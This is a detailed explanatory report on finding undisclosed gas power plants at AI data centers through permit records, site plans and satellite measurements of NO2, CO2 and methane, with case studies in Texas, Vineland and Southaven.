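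In Texas, a plant below the thresholds can get a standard permit. TCEQ wrote the terms in advance, so the owner only has to register and can have approval within weeks. The public could comment on those terms when TCEQ adopted them in 2007, but individual registrations involve no public notice or right to a hearing. Hester reports an estimate by the Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit, that two dozen of about 130 gas plants proposed in Texas will use standard permits. A simpler procedure, the permit by rule, can cover emergency diesel generators totaling more than 150 MW at one site, also without individual notice.

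These approvals can take only about three weeks. Misae Gas Power applied on December 23, 2025, to install 206 gas generators with 519 MW of capacity at a data center outside San Antonio, and received its permit on January 14. Hester describes a 519 MW plant approved in three weeks as an example of quick full review. But TCEQ allowed 30 days for comments on GW Ranch, and Misae is permitted to emit 133 tons of particulates, which is below the 250-ton threshold, so the plant may well have used a lighter procedure. Either way, a searcher who checked once a month could have missed the whole process for a plant five times the size of the reference site.

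Such a plant gets no newspaper notice or public hearing, but its registration still goes into the regulator's records, where people can find it by searching.

### How Cleanview builds its tracker

Cleanview's staff check the Texas permit database every day, according to its *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. They noticed when approvals for data center gas plants stopped in September 2026, after the governor ordered a pause, and when approvals resumed in November. Cleanview counted 38 pending applications at that point.

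The work began with a survey of 46 data centers that planned to generate their own power. Thomas based it on permits and equipment orders, because a press release describes only what a developer hopes to build. He found a specific equipment deal at about two-thirds of the sites. Quarterly reports then proved too slow, so Cleanview replaced them with a tracker updated daily. For each plant, the tracker lists the location, the data center supplied, the make, model, number and capacity of the generators, and whether each generator is operating or planned.

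The staff often collect dozens of documents for one project. Air permits identify the machines, and county site plans show where the buildings and generators will go. Securities filings, in which listed companies tell investors about their business, can connect a project to the companies paying for it. Satellite images then show whether anyone is building. For example, Fermi America describes its Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but as of June, Cleanview had seen no noticeable activity there for months.

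Unbuilt plants are the main source of false leads in this kind of search. Of the 24 GW of on-site gas plants with permits at Texas data centers in mid-November, only about 3 GW was operating or under construction. A permit search can also miss turbines that are already being installed. Near Brownsville, Cleanview's images showed SpaceX installing temporary turbines before it had its permit.

Comparing a site's computer halls with its permitted power can expose a gap that neither record shows alone. In Shackelford County, Vantage was building all ten halls of a campus for OpenAI while its power supplier, VoltaGrid, had a permit for 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needed. VoltaGrid had applied for a larger permit, which explained the gap, and in November it received one for 620 engines and 2,582 MW, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power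 Plant*. A similar gap at a site with no pending application would be a good reason to look for generators.

Cleanview's best evidence that its method can find plants before the press does is the large plant that started operating with almost no media coverage. The company's announcement, which advertised a subscription, does not name the plant, so outsiders cannot tell how early its staff found the site or which document they used. Journalists could still plausibly have overlooked a large plant with a public permit. Griffin Bird, who tracks gas plants for the Environmental Integrity Project, told Inside Climate News in January that his group was struggling to keep up with the new projects. An owner may escape notice while a filing goes unread, but anyone who searches the database properly can find it.

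### DataOne: generators with no permit to find

DataOne is building a 300 MW data center in Vineland, New Jersey, for Nebius, a Dutch company that will supply the computing power to Microsoft. DataOne applied for a permit for more than 30 large gas engines. The state found several deficiencies in the application, and DataOne withdrew it in May 2026 in favor of fuel cells. As of August, the regulator had not issued a permit for generators at the site or received a new application.

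Yet the site had 62 gas generators, each the size of a tractor-trailer. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* describes thermal drone footage from that month that shows at least 45 of them running. Each is rated at 1,982 kW, according to CBS News' *New Jersey hits Vineland data center with over $1 million fine*, so the site had about 123 MW of capacity, with at least 89 MW of it in use. New Jersey requires a permit for any generator of 37 kW or more, and each of these was over fifty times that size. A plant bigger than the reference site was running about a mile from two schools, and a search of the permit files could have found at most a withdrawn application for different engines.

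It is uncertain how long the generators had been running. Floodlight cites maintenance logs suggesting that DataOne turned on the first ones in October 2025. But state inspectors saw no generators when they visited in December, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined more than $1 million*. The inspectors may not have seen that part of the site, or the machines in the logs may not have been there yet. One couple living less than a mile away has complained of a constant hum since November, which fits the October date better. A data intelligence company's drone footage appears to show 25 generators running in late June. Inspectors found them on July 29, about three weeks before Floodlight's flight, but the public learned of them only from Floodlight.

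If the logs are right, the state took more than nine months to find an unpermitted plant at an address it had already inspected. In June, Cleanview had reported that Nebius was struggling to get an air permit for the on-site plant, and that seven of the nine batches of computing it owed Microsoft depended on that plant starting in 2026. Neighbors were complaining about noise at the same time. Together, the missing permit, the delivery dates and the noise were good grounds for an earlier inspection.

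On September 22, 2026, the state fined DataOne $1.07 million and ordered it to apply for permits or stop. The company can ask for an administrative hearing, according to Hayes (2026) in *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility*. DataOne calls the generators temporary and disputes the state's decision on them, but has promised to apply. The state let them run for another 45 days, according to Simon (2026) in *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal*. The fine is less than 0.01% of the $17 billion contract with Microsoft. A penalty that small would hardly deter an owner who was already breaking an international agreement.

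A new law in New Jersey may make this kind of plant easier to detect. It requires data centers to report their electricity and water use every six months, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ high-density data center hit with $1 million fine*. If a site reports using far more electricity than its utility sold it, it must be generating the rest. This check depends on honest reports and only covers data centers the state already knows about.

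### Company names, confidentiality and closed files

The name on a permit usually belongs to the company that runs the generators, and there may be several companies between it and the user of the chips. At Vineland, the chain runs from DataOne through Nebius to Microsoft. The applicant's name at GW Ranch pointed to its parent company, but a casual reader in Southaven would not have connected the name MZX Tech to xAI. Projects have cover names too, such as "Project Eagle", the registered name of a data center in Wharton County, Texas. A shell company makes it harder to learn who is behind a plant, but the permit still gives the plant's location and size, which is enough information to send an inspector.

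Confidentiality agreements mostly limit what people can say before a developer applies for permits. Developers often ask local officials to sign them. In September 2026, Pacifico was discussing a second, similar project with officials in neighboring Brewster County. Cantrell (2026) reported the talks in *Developer behind Amazon's Pecos County data center approaches Brewster County officials* while the project was still only a possibility. If those officials had signed confidentiality agreements, the first public sign of the project might have been the permit application. An agreement with a customer can also keep the customer's name out of the application. The Clean Air Act protects trade secrets in such files but not emissions data, which a searcher needs to estimate the plant's size.

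A false description of the plant's purpose would hinder detection more. Pacifico had no reason to hide that its turbines would power computers, but an owner who did could describe the customer as a factory. The permit would still lead a searcher to the power plant. To show that the description was false, the searcher would need evidence from building registrations, purchases of cooling equipment or an inspection.

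Tracing a plant this way also depends on the government requiring permits and making them public. Where permits are secret, an outside searcher loses the list of machines, the stack positions and the emissions limit. An international agreement could give inspectors the right to see the permits, but a government hiding its own site would control both the permits and any list of plants it handed over.

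## Nitrogen dioxide over Southaven: measuring one gas plant from orbit

A government that hides a data center can also withhold its permits, but other countries' satellites can still measure the air above it. Nitrogen dioxide (NO2) is a useful gas to look for because it lasts only hours in the air, so high readings stay near their source. Two research groups used it to study xAI's gas-turbine plant at Southaven. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) estimated the plant's emissions from satellite readings. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the turbines had caused a rise in NO2 in the area. Both groups concluded that the turbines had raised NO2 there by about half. But their emission figures differ by a factor of four, and the size of the smallest plant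 this method could find depends heavily on which figure is right.

### How a satellite measures NO2

NO2 absorbs violet and blue light. A spectrometer in orbit splits sunlight reflected from the Earth into narrow bands of color and compares it with light measured directly from the sun. *Abrupt declines in tropospheric nitrogen dioxide over China* (2020) describes this comparison for wavelengths between 400 and 496 nanometers. The missing light in that range shows how much NO2 the sunlight passed through on its way down and back up.

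Because the light travels at a slant, analysts convert this amount into a column, the amount directly above one spot, by dividing it by a correction factor. The factor depends on the angles of the sun and satellite and on how the NO2 is distributed by height. The satellite doesn't measure that distribution, so analysts take it from a global chemistry model. The model leaves out the Southaven turbines, so it underestimates the NO2 near the ground. According to Qiang and colleagues, this tends to make the increase look smaller than it was.

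This section gives nitrogen dioxide columns in units of 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter. Before the turbines started, the column within 10 km of the Southaven plant averaged 2.2 units.

Both groups relied mainly on TEMPO, a NASA instrument that stays above North America and takes hourly readings in daylight. Each of its pixels covers about 2 by 4.5 km, roughly 20 times the area of the Southaven property, so TEMPO cannot show individual stacks. The European instrument TROPOMI observes the whole world, but its pixels cover about twice the area of TEMPO's. *CityAQVis* (2025) reports that TROPOMI scans a strip about 2,600 km wide and passes over each place around 1:30 in the afternoon.

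### From a column to an emission rate

A turbine emits NOx mostly as nitric oxide, which these instruments don't measure. The nitric oxide becomes NO2 by reacting with ozone in the surrounding air. Close to the stacks, the exhaust uses up the ozone, which delays this reaction. Far downwind, the NOx turns into nitric acid. In between, nitric oxide and NO2 reach a fairly steady balance, where Gauld and colleagues assume 1.38 kg of NOx for every kilogram of NO2.

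An estimate from one satellite pass can have a random error of more than 50 percent, mostly because the wind speed is uncertain. Gauld and colleagues therefore averaged all the cloud-free readings from each two-week period. They first rotated each image around the plant so that the wind always blew the same way. This lined up the plumes, which a simple average would have smeared in every direction the wind had blown, while random noise averaged out. They discarded images taken when the wind was below 3 meters a second.

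To get an emission rate from the averaged plume, they used what is known as the cross-sectional flux method:

Q = r × U × ∫ ΔΩ(y) dy

Q is the emission rate of NOx, r is the ratio of NOx to NO2, and U is the wind speed. ΔΩ is the NO2 column above the background, in mass per square meter, and y is the distance across the plume. The integral adds up the extra NO2 along a line across the plume, which gives the mass in each meter of the plume's length. Multiplying that by the wind speed gives the mass crossing the line every second, and multiplying by r converts NO2 to NOx.

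With ordinary low-NOx burners, the 100 MW reference site emits 42 kg of NOx an hour, or 11.7 grams a second. In a wind of 5 meters a second, the formula gives 11.7 ÷ (1.38 × 5), or 1.7 grams of NO2 per meter of plume length. If the plume is 5 km wide, that is 0.34 milligrams per square meter, or 0.44 units, about a fifth of the average column around Southaven before the turbines started. With catalysts, the same site would add less than 0.04 units.

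### The satellite estimate: 870 kg an hour

Gauld and colleagues first compared April–July 2025 with the same months of 2026. The average nitrogen dioxide column within 10 km of the plant rose from 2.2 to 3.3 units. The highest readings had been over Memphis, to the northeast, but in 2026 they were immediately north of the plant, in the direction of the average wind.

They considered two other explanations. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) runs a gas-fired power station about 1.5 km north of the turbines, but its stack monitors recorded only about 20 kg of NOx an hour in both periods. Winds were about 15 percent weaker in 2026, which lets pollution build up, but the peak reading rose by 66 percent.

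Before measuring emissions, the researchers had to remove the NO2 that came from the city. They took the wind-rotated average for December 2024 to June 2025, scaled it to match the upwind air in each later period, and subtracted it. Then they applied the formula at many distances downwind and averaged the highest fifth of the results. This leaves out the stretches near the stacks and far downwind, where the chemistry makes the estimate too low.

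The group tested the method on seven other US power plants that have continuous monitors in their stacks. The satellite estimates rose and fell with the monitor readings but were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so the group multiplied its Southaven results by that factor.

The plume first appeared in December 2025, four months after the first turbines arrived, with emissions of 530 ± 220 kg an hour. Emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kg an hour after February 2026 and peaked at about 1,250 in August.

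The group finds that the average is about 19 times higher than the 47 kg an hour expected under the permit for the 41 permanent turbines. The permit does not cover the temporary turbines, so the ratio mostly shows how much difference catalysts make. This analysis could not have detected emissions of 47 kg an hour, which matters more than the ratio to anyone searching for hidden plants. The permanent plant will have a capacity of about 1,240 MW, so a gas plant of more than a gigawatt could run beside a city without this analysis detecting it, provided its catalysts worked.

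### Testing for other causes

Qiang and colleagues took the average NO2 column within 5 km of the turbines and subtracted a weighted average of places 10 to 20 km away, chosen to have similar roads, traffic and past NO2. They then paired each 2026 reading with readings from the same day and hour in 2024 and 2025, which removes the effect of the seasons.

From April to July the difference grew by 1.10 units, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.58 to 1.66. In August and September it grew by 2.69 units. TROPOMI, which has a different orbit and processing method, recorded a difference of 0.05 to 0.21 units in the spring and early summer of every year from 2019 to 2025. In 2026 that difference was 0.79 units higher than in the previous two years.

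The wind offered a good way to tell a new source from old ones. Rotating the readings from all three years using the 2026 wind directions showed that the downwind side had gained 1.51 units relative to the upwind side. The gain was only 0.06 with the 2024 directions and 0.25 with the 2025 directions. Roads, factories and older power stations were there in all three years, so their NO2 should largely cancel out. The NO2 that remained followed the 2026 winds, as it would if it came from a new source at the site. The increase also fell by half within about 4 km of the turbines and grew as xAI added turbines without catalysts.

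The group then checked other possible sources:

- **Nearby power stations.** The TVA's two nearby plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they reported.
- **Construction.** NO2 did not rise while xAI was building at the site before the turbines arrived, or at a large data center under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana.
- **Wildfire smoke.** Leaving out smoky days reduced the spring increase only slightly, to 1.00.
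- **Weather and changes in data processing.** None of 15 other cities in the same TEMPO scans showed a significant rise in spring.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that the turbines were responsible. Ground monitors would have missed the increase, because the nearest recently active official NO2 monitor is 25 km away.

The group calculated emissions without the satellite data, by multiplying each turbine's capacity, running hours, fuel use and emission factor. They used the running hours that xAI's consultant reported for June 2026. This gave 216 kg of NOx an hour for April to July, or 162 to 269 depending on how hard the turbines were running. As a check, they combined records of gas deliveries to the site with emission tests on two similar turbines in California, and got 181 to 309 kg an hour for mid-July to September.

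### Why the factor of four matters

The estimates of 870 and 216 kg an hour cover heavily overlapping periods, so timing cannot explain much of the difference. The correction factor of 1.78 explains part of the gap, but without it Gauld and colleagues' estimate would still be 489 kg an hour, more than twice the other group's.

The June records imply that the turbines without catalysts generated about 510 MW on average. If they emitted 870 kg an hour at that output, their exhaust would have contained roughly 100 ppm of NOx, by the reference site's conversion, whereas the engineering estimate implies closer to 25 ppm. The turbines may have emitted much more than their specifications indicate, perhaps because the water injection meant to limit NOx worked badly. The satellite estimate could also be too high, since Gauld and colleagues calibrated it on power plants far from cities. Gas deliveries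 support the reported running hours, but the emission factors for these turbines come from manufacturers, general government values and tests elsewhere. Without measurements from the stacks at Southaven, it is hard to say which estimate is closer.

The disagreement also affects the detection limit. Qiang and colleagues calculate that their method would have detected the plant at about 101 kg an hour, or at 150 kg an hour for an 80 percent chance of detection. Both numbers assume that the plant emitted 216 kg an hour. If it emitted 870 kg an hour, the same change in NO2 corresponds to four times the emissions, and the limits rise to about 400 and 600 kg an hour.

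The smallest change the group could reliably detect also depended on location. It was 0.77 units at Southaven but only about 0.20 at Richland Parish. If a kilogram of NOx has the same effect on the column in both places, 0.20 units corresponds to about 40 kg an hour on the lower estimate or 160 on the higher one. In a place like Richland Parish, the reference site, at 42 kg an hour, would be barely detectable if the lower estimate is right and well below the detection limit if the higher one is. In either case, the analyst would need to know where to look and have readings from before the plant started.

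The groups also differ on how soon the plant became detectable. Gauld and colleagues saw a plume in December 2025. Qiang and colleagues estimate that emissions stayed between 19 and 120 kg an hour until March 2026, near or below their detection limit. When they added up readings month by month from February, the increase became statistically clear only in May, nine months after the first turbines arrived.

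### Searching without a known location

The method used by Gauld and colleagues can measure a suspected site but cannot search a country for unknown ones, because it requires the plant's location in advance. They rotated every image around the plant's known position and accepted only plumes that began within 10 km of it.

Qiang and colleagues ran a search that used no list of emission sources. They placed points 5 km apart across the contiguous United States and calculated how much NO2 had risen at each one compared with its surroundings. They kept only increases that appeared in at least three of the four months from April to July and did not come mostly from one month. They repeated the search with 60 combinations of settings, of which 52 produced a usable ranking. Southaven came first in 22 of these and second in the other 30, each time behind the site of a Colorado wildfire. It came first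 in all 12 usable rankings that covered the full four months. For August and September together, it ranked first among 227,072 grid cells.

So a satellite search could have found Southaven, at least once the plant had grown past a gigawatt and analysts had several months of data. But the researchers already knew the plant was there when they ran the search. They also ranked places by the change in nitrogen dioxide, which would miss a plant already running in the earlier years. When they ranked by 2026 levels instead, Southaven fell to ninth, behind long-established industrial centers.

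A smaller plant would be much harder to pick out. Even on the lower emission estimate, the reference site would raise the local difference by only about 0.2 units. Lafayette, Louisiana, showed an apparent rise of 0.23 units over the same months, even though it was one of the 15 comparison cities that the researchers chose for having no large new source nearby. A ranking long enough to include the reference site would probably contain many places like Lafayette. Someone would have to check each one for a plant by other means, then work out what any plant they found was powering.

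TEMPO covers only North America, so a search of most other countries would have to rely on TROPOMI's one pass a day. Neither group tested a search that used TROPOMI alone and started without known locations.

### The earlier dispute over Colossus 1

Researchers had already disagreed about air pollution from xAI's first site in Memphis. At TIME's request, a team at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, compared satellite readings from before and after June 2024. *Inside Memphis' Battle Against Elon Musk's xAI Data Center* (Chow, 2025) reports that average NO2 in South Memphis had risen by 3 percent, and that peak levels had risen by 79 percent immediately around the data center and by 9 percent in nearby Boxtown. But University of Memphis researchers wrote in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, carried by AM 920 The Answer, that air pollution had become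 only slightly worse.

Both can be true, because a plume reaches any one place only when the wind blows toward it. Suppose a place normally has an NO2 level of 100 and the plume adds 79 on one day in 25. Its peak goes up by 79 percent, but its yearly average goes up by only about 3 percent.

Plume height can also make satellite readings differ from what people breathe. A column measurement includes NO2 hundreds of meters up, where hot exhaust tends to rise. In the model that Qiang and colleagues used for Southaven, most of the NOx from turbines without catalysts entered the air at around 300 meters. Ground-level readings near a plant can therefore stay fairly low while the column above it increases.

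Other evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Chunrong Jia of the University of Memphis had modeled the turbines earlier and found no threat to local air quality, provided xAI's own claims were accurate, according to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality*. The city paid for air tests on June 13 and 16, 2025. MLK50, a Memphis newsroom, reports that the city called the results "only a snapshot in time" but also "definitive and reassuring." In the example above, tests on two randomly chosen days would miss the plume 92 percent of the time.

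The peak gives a searcher a better clue than the average, but it is less reliable because one or two days of unusual weather can change it. Qiang and colleagues compared the fall of 2024 with the fall of 2023 at Colossus 1 and found a rise of 0.25 units, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.46. They did not attribute the rise to xAI because another TVA power station stands 1.7 km away. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *‘How come I can’t breathe?’* that by the following spring the site had 35 turbines, none with the pollution controls that federal rules typically require. Even when a site has few controls on its exhaust, its emissions can be hard to separate from those of a neighboring power station.

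### Detection limits elsewhere

Southaven was unusual in having hourly readings, a known position and clean years for comparison. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Global variability in the detectability of power plant NO2 plumes from space*, give a better idea of what TROPOMI can detect elsewhere. They used its images of more than 6,000 of the world's highest-emitting power plants, along with hourly stack measurements from 500 plants in the United States. On average, TROPOMI had an even chance of detecting the plume from a plant emitting about 400 kg of NOx an hour. Detection rates ranged from under 20 percent to over 60 percent, depending on the wind, the brightness of the ground and the viewing angle. The paper was still under peer review in March 2026.

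Scaling up the reference site's emissions shows how large a simple-cycle plant would need to be to reach these limits. The first limit below is the lower estimate from Southaven, and it applies to a known site with months of TEMPO readings.

| NOx in the exhaust | Reference site | Size at 100 kg an hour (Qiang and colleagues) | Size at 400 kg an hour (Huang and Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ppm | 42 kg an hour | 240 MW | 950 MW |
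| 9 ppm | 15 kg an hour | 660 MW | 2,700 MW |
| 2 ppm | 3 kg an hour | 3,000 MW | 12,000 MW |

Even GW Ranch might be hard to see. At its permit limit, it would emit about 290 kg of NOx an hour, and TROPOMI would have less than a 50% chance of detecting the plume at that rate.

Catalysts make the biggest difference to detection because they remove the gas being measured. At Southaven, turbines without them produced about 78 percent of the electricity but 98 percent of the NOx, according to Qiang and colleagues. The group also checked a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, where each of the 10 planned turbines has a catalyst. The change there was 0.19 units, and the interval included zero. Catalysts also work on trailer-mounted turbines, as 14 units at Southaven show, so a plant can be built quickly and still have low NOx emissions.

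Clouds hide the NO2 beneath them and reduce the number of usable days. When Qiang and colleagues applied a strict cloud limit to all three years, between 12 and 40 days remained in each season, compared with 113 in spring and 41 in late summer without the limit. The increase was still clear at Southaven, but a weaker source in a cloudy region might take much longer to detect.

Dark ground and water reflect less light, which weakens the signal from air near the surface. At sea, wind changes the shape of the waves and so how much light the water reflects. *Supervised segmentation of NO2 plumes from individual ships using TROPOMI satellite data* (2022) reports that ships were harder to detect in weak winds. On land, weak winds can help by letting NO2 build up near its source. At Southaven, periods with wind below 3 meters a second made up only 37 percent of the observations but accounted for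 about three-quarters of the spring increase. Such calm periods make a source easier to notice, but the flux formula is poor at measuring emissions in them.

NO2 from a city varies with traffic and weather. Subtracting earlier readings removes much of it, as at Southaven, but a plant's NO2 can still be impossible to distinguish from that of other large sources nearby. According to the paper on ships, there was no evidence that anyone could detect a ship's plume beneath thick pollution drifting off the land.

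Sharper images can help separate neighboring sources. In 2024, Varon, who also worked on the 870 kg estimate, helped measure NO2 plumes in images from Landsat and Sentinel-2, two series of satellites that mainly photograph the land. Their pixels are tens of meters across or smaller, fine enough to trace a plume to a particular plant. But their cameras record a few broad bands of color instead of a detailed spectrum, so they can detect only much denser plumes. They are better suited to locating a strong source within an area TROPOMI has already flagged than to finding a plant TROPOMI missed. For a plant with catalysts, carbon dioxide is a more promising gas to look for, because catalysts don't remove it and some instruments can measure it together with NO2.

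## Carbon dioxide and methane: what plume-imaging satellites can see of a gas plant

The 100 MW reference site emits about 53 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) an hour, over a thousand times the weight of the NOx it emits with ordinary low-NOx burners. But the CO2 is harder for most satellites to detect than the NOx, because the air already contains so much CO2. A few satellites now take images sharp enough to show one plant's CO2 plume. Some of these can also detect methane, the main component of natural gas, which piston engines release because they don't burn all their fuel.

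### A small excess over a large background

At a concentration of about 425 parts per million (ppm), the atmosphere holds roughly 6.7 kg of CO2 above every square meter of ground. If a wind of 5 meters a second carried the reference site's exhaust away in a plume 5 km wide, the NO2 column would rise, with ordinary burners, by about a fifth of its level around Southaven before the turbines there started running. The CO2 column would rise by 0.6 grams per square meter, less than one part in ten thousand. The CO2 that forests, soils and oceans absorb and release can easily hide such a small increase.

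The plume is much denser near the stacks. Where it is 100 meters wide, it adds about 29 grams of carbon dioxide per square meter, or 0.4 percent of the amount already in the air column. A 30-meter pixel can fall entirely inside the plume there, while a pixel several kilometers across averages the plume with the clean air on either side.

NASA's OCO-2 and OCO-3 measure CO2 precisely but have large pixels. According to *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system* (Duren, Cusworth and colleagues, 2025), such instruments can only sometimes detect a single source, and only if it emits about 1,600 tonnes an hour. A simple-cycle plant would need a capacity of about 3,000 MW to emit that much. OCO-2 also observes only a narrow strip on each pass. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024) cites a study that obtained only 20 usable snapshots of 14 large power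 plants from 2014 to 2018.

### From an image to an emission rate

An imaging spectrometer records a spectrum for every pixel, from visible light to the shortwave infrared. CO2 absorbs sunlight strongly at wavelengths near 2,000 nanometers, and methane near 2,300. As with NO2, software calculates the amount of gas from the light absorbed at those wavelengths. An analyst or a program then outlines the plume, which is the group of pixels with elevated gas readings that stretches downwind from the source.

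Most teams then calculate the emission rate with the integrated mass enhancement method:

Q = U × M / L

The emission rate is Q = UM/L, where M is the mass of extra gas inside the plume's outline and L is the plume's length, usually taken as the square root of its area. U is an effective wind speed, which many teams calculate as 0.34 times the wind speed at a height of 10 meters, plus 0.44 meters a second. If the wind at that height is 3 meters a second, U is 1.46 meters a second. If a plume with an L of 500 meters then contains 38 kg of extra methane, the source is emitting 0.11 kg a second, or 400 kg an hour.

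### EnMAP over Saudi Arabia and South Africa

Germany designed its EnMAP satellite to study the land surface. It has 30-meter pixels, but its spectral bands are coarse for measuring gases. Even so, Borger, Beirle and colleagues (2025) used it to map nitrogen dioxide and carbon dioxide together over individual power plants in Saudi Arabia and South Africa's Highveld (*High-resolution observations of NO2 and CO2 emission plumes from EnMAP satellite measurements*).

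The images show nitric oxide turning into NO2 as the exhaust travels downwind. *High-resolution satellite measurements of NO2 and CO2 in power plant plumes* (Wagner, Beirle and Borger, 2024), an earlier conference paper on the same work, reports that the images can also separate plumes from plants only a few hundred meters apart. TEMPO could not separate plumes that close together, and an image this sharp would have made it much easier to distinguish Colossus 1 from the power station 1.7 km away. But Wagner and colleagues cautioned that the CO2 signal was close to EnMAP's detection limit.

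The Highveld's large coal-fired stations have capacities of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 MW. Coal plants emit around a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so a 3,000 MW station at full output emits about 3,000 tonnes an hour, over fifty times the reference site's 53 tonnes. If EnMAP can only just measure CO2 from plants like these, it has little chance of detecting the reference site's emissions.

Measuring NO2 and CO2 together also gives the ratio between them. Heidelberg University's *First simultaneous satellite measurements of NO2 and CO2 plumes over power plants* suggests that these ratios could help calibrate methods that estimate CO2 from NO2 alone. Such methods would be risky for data center plants, because an analyst who assumed the wrong equipment could be off by a factor of twelve. The reference site emits 0.8 kg of NOx per tonne of CO2 with ordinary burners but less than 0.07 kg with catalysts.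 A strong CO2 plume with hardly any NO2 would suggest that a plant had catalysts.

### Blinded tests with methane

Researchers have tested methane imaging by releasing measured amounts of gas as satellites pass overhead, without telling the teams analyzing the images how much gas was released or whether any was. Several of the same instruments can map CO2, so these tests help show how far to trust their predicted CO2 detection limits.

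In *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents*, researchers released methane 82 times, at rates from about 30 to 1,600 kg an hour. The smallest release that a team detected from satellite data was about 30 kg an hour, and 55 percent of the teams' estimates were within 50 percent of the true rate.

A longer test ran throughout 2025 in the desert at Casa Grande, Arizona. *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test* describes how the researchers sent gas from trailers through flow meters and out of a stack for about 8 to 12 minutes at a time. They released nothing on roughly a third of the satellite passes. Fifteen teams submitted results, each using one to seven satellites. The researchers revealed the true release rates only after each quarter's deadline.

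| Satellite | Releases detected | False alarms when no gas came out |
|---|---|---|
| Tanager-1, analyzed by Carbon Mapper | 31 of 31 | 0 of 5 |
| GHGSat | 47 of 51 | 1 of 9 |
| EnMAP, teams in three or more quarters | 80 to 92 percent | none for five of seven teams |
| PRISMA, teams in three or more quarters | 67 to 89 percent | none for six of seven teams |
| EMIT | 60 to 100 percent, on seven releases at most | none for most teams |
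| Sentinel-2 | 0 to 76 percent | 0 to 55 percent |

Tanager-1 and GHGSat, the two systems designed to find gas plumes, did best. Sentinel-2 would be the most convenient for a search because its images are free and cover wide areas, but it did badly. The team that found the most releases in its images also reported gas on more than half of the passes when none was being released. A search of a whole country would include so many scenes without a plume that even a much lower rate of false alarms could overwhelm the people checking them.

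The teams were less accurate at estimating how much gas was released, and results for one satellite depended heavily on who analyzed the images. The study's fitted lines imply that one team using EnMAP would report a 1,000 kg/h release as about 650 kg/h on average, while another would report it as about 1,290 kg/h. Some of the error comes from wind, because the wind speeds that teams took from weather services agreed only weakly to moderately with measurements at the site.

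Casa Grande was also an unusually easy place to detect methane. The ground is bright and even, the sky is usually clear, and the teams knew exactly where the stack was. The Dutch space research organization SRON faintly saw some plumes at the stack that it would not have reported with confidence in ordinary monitoring.

Results from the Permian Basin, the large oil and gas region of Texas and New Mexico, give a more realistic estimate of what Tanager-1 can detect. Small leaks there should outnumber large ones, but the satellite's published detections become scarcer below 200 to 400 kg an hour, which suggests that it misses many plumes below that range. That range is about three times the limit of 64 to 126 kg an hour that Duren and colleagues had predicted.

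### Whether a satellite would see 100 MW or 1 GW

Tanager-1 is the satellite most likely to detect the reference site's CO2. Planet Labs launched it in August 2024, and the nonprofit Carbon Mapper analyzes its images for gas plumes. Duren and colleagues predict that it can detect CO2 sources of about 10 to 19 tonnes an hour, assuming fairly bright ground, the sun 45 degrees from overhead and a wind of 3 meters a second. The reference site emits three to five times as much. But if the factor of three from the Permian also applies to CO2, the practical limit rises to about 30 to 60 tonnes an hour, and the site's emissions fall within that range.

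A good image of a working 100 MW gas plant should therefore show its plume, but strong wind or dark ground could hide it, so a single image without a plume would not mean that the plant was idle or absent. A 1 GW plant would emit 530 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour, and Tanager-1 should detect that plume in almost any clear daytime image.

EnMAP, Italy's PRISMA and NASA's EMIT are less sensitive. Duren and colleagues expect each to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a methane source only if it emits at least 1,000 kg an hour. Tanager-1's predicted detection limit for CO2 is about 150 times its limit for methane. If that ratio holds for the other three, their CO2 limit would be about 150 tonnes an hour. They would miss the reference site but probably detect the 1 GW plant. The weak CO2 signal in the EnMAP study suggests this estimate may be optimistic for EnMAP.

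Europe's planned CO2M satellites will measure CO2 and NO2 together over much wider areas. Their pixels will be about 2 km across, with a required CO2 precision of about 0.7 ppm. In a wind of 5 meters a second, the reference site would add about 0.1 ppm to such a pixel, and a 1 GW plant would add about 0.9 ppm. *CO2–NO2 reconstruction for improved CO2 emissions* (Borsdorff, 2026) uses the clearer NO2 signal to improve CO2 estimates, but a plant with catalysts would emit little NO2.

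| Instrument | Approximate CO2 limit, tonnes an hour | 100 MW plant (53 tonnes) | 1 GW plant (530 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCO-2 and OCO-3 | 1,600 | no | no |
| CO2M (planned) | 400, from its required precision | no | borderline |
| EnMAP, PRISMA and EMIT | 150, scaled from methane | no | probably |
| Tanager-1 | 10 to 19 predicted, perhaps 30 to 60 in practice | in good conditions | yes |
| Spectrometers on aircraft | 8 | yes | yes |

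Tanager-1, EnMAP, PRISMA, EMIT and GHGSat all supplied usable images in the last quarter of the 2025 tests. GHGSat is a fleet run by a Canadian company of the same name. It had 15 working satellites after four launches in 2025 and observes CO2 as well as methane, according to SpaceQ's *GHGSat 2025 report reveals widespread methane emissions and reporting gaps* (2026). Each GHGSat image covers an area about 12 km on a side, so the fleet is better at checking a suspected site than at looking for unknown ones.

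Averaging several images could help the less sensitive satellites. *Satellite observations of nitrous oxide emissions from adipic acid production* (2026) describes averaging clear EMIT images of two sites in China, using the same kind of wind rotation as Gauld and colleagues. If the noise is random, averaging nine images reduces it to a third. That would lower a detection limit of 150 tonnes an hour to 50, just low enough to detect the reference site, but the analyst would have to know where to center the images.

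Searching without a location takes much longer. Tanager-1 can photograph at most about 250,000 square kilometers a day, so one pass over all the world's land would take about 600 days even without clouds. Planet plans to have four Tanagers, which would cut this to about 150 days. Carbon Mapper also directs much of its share of the satellite's time to places already known to emit. But it checks every Tanager image for both gases, including images taken for other purposes, and publishes what it finds. A hidden plant could therefore be found in an image that someone ordered to study crops.

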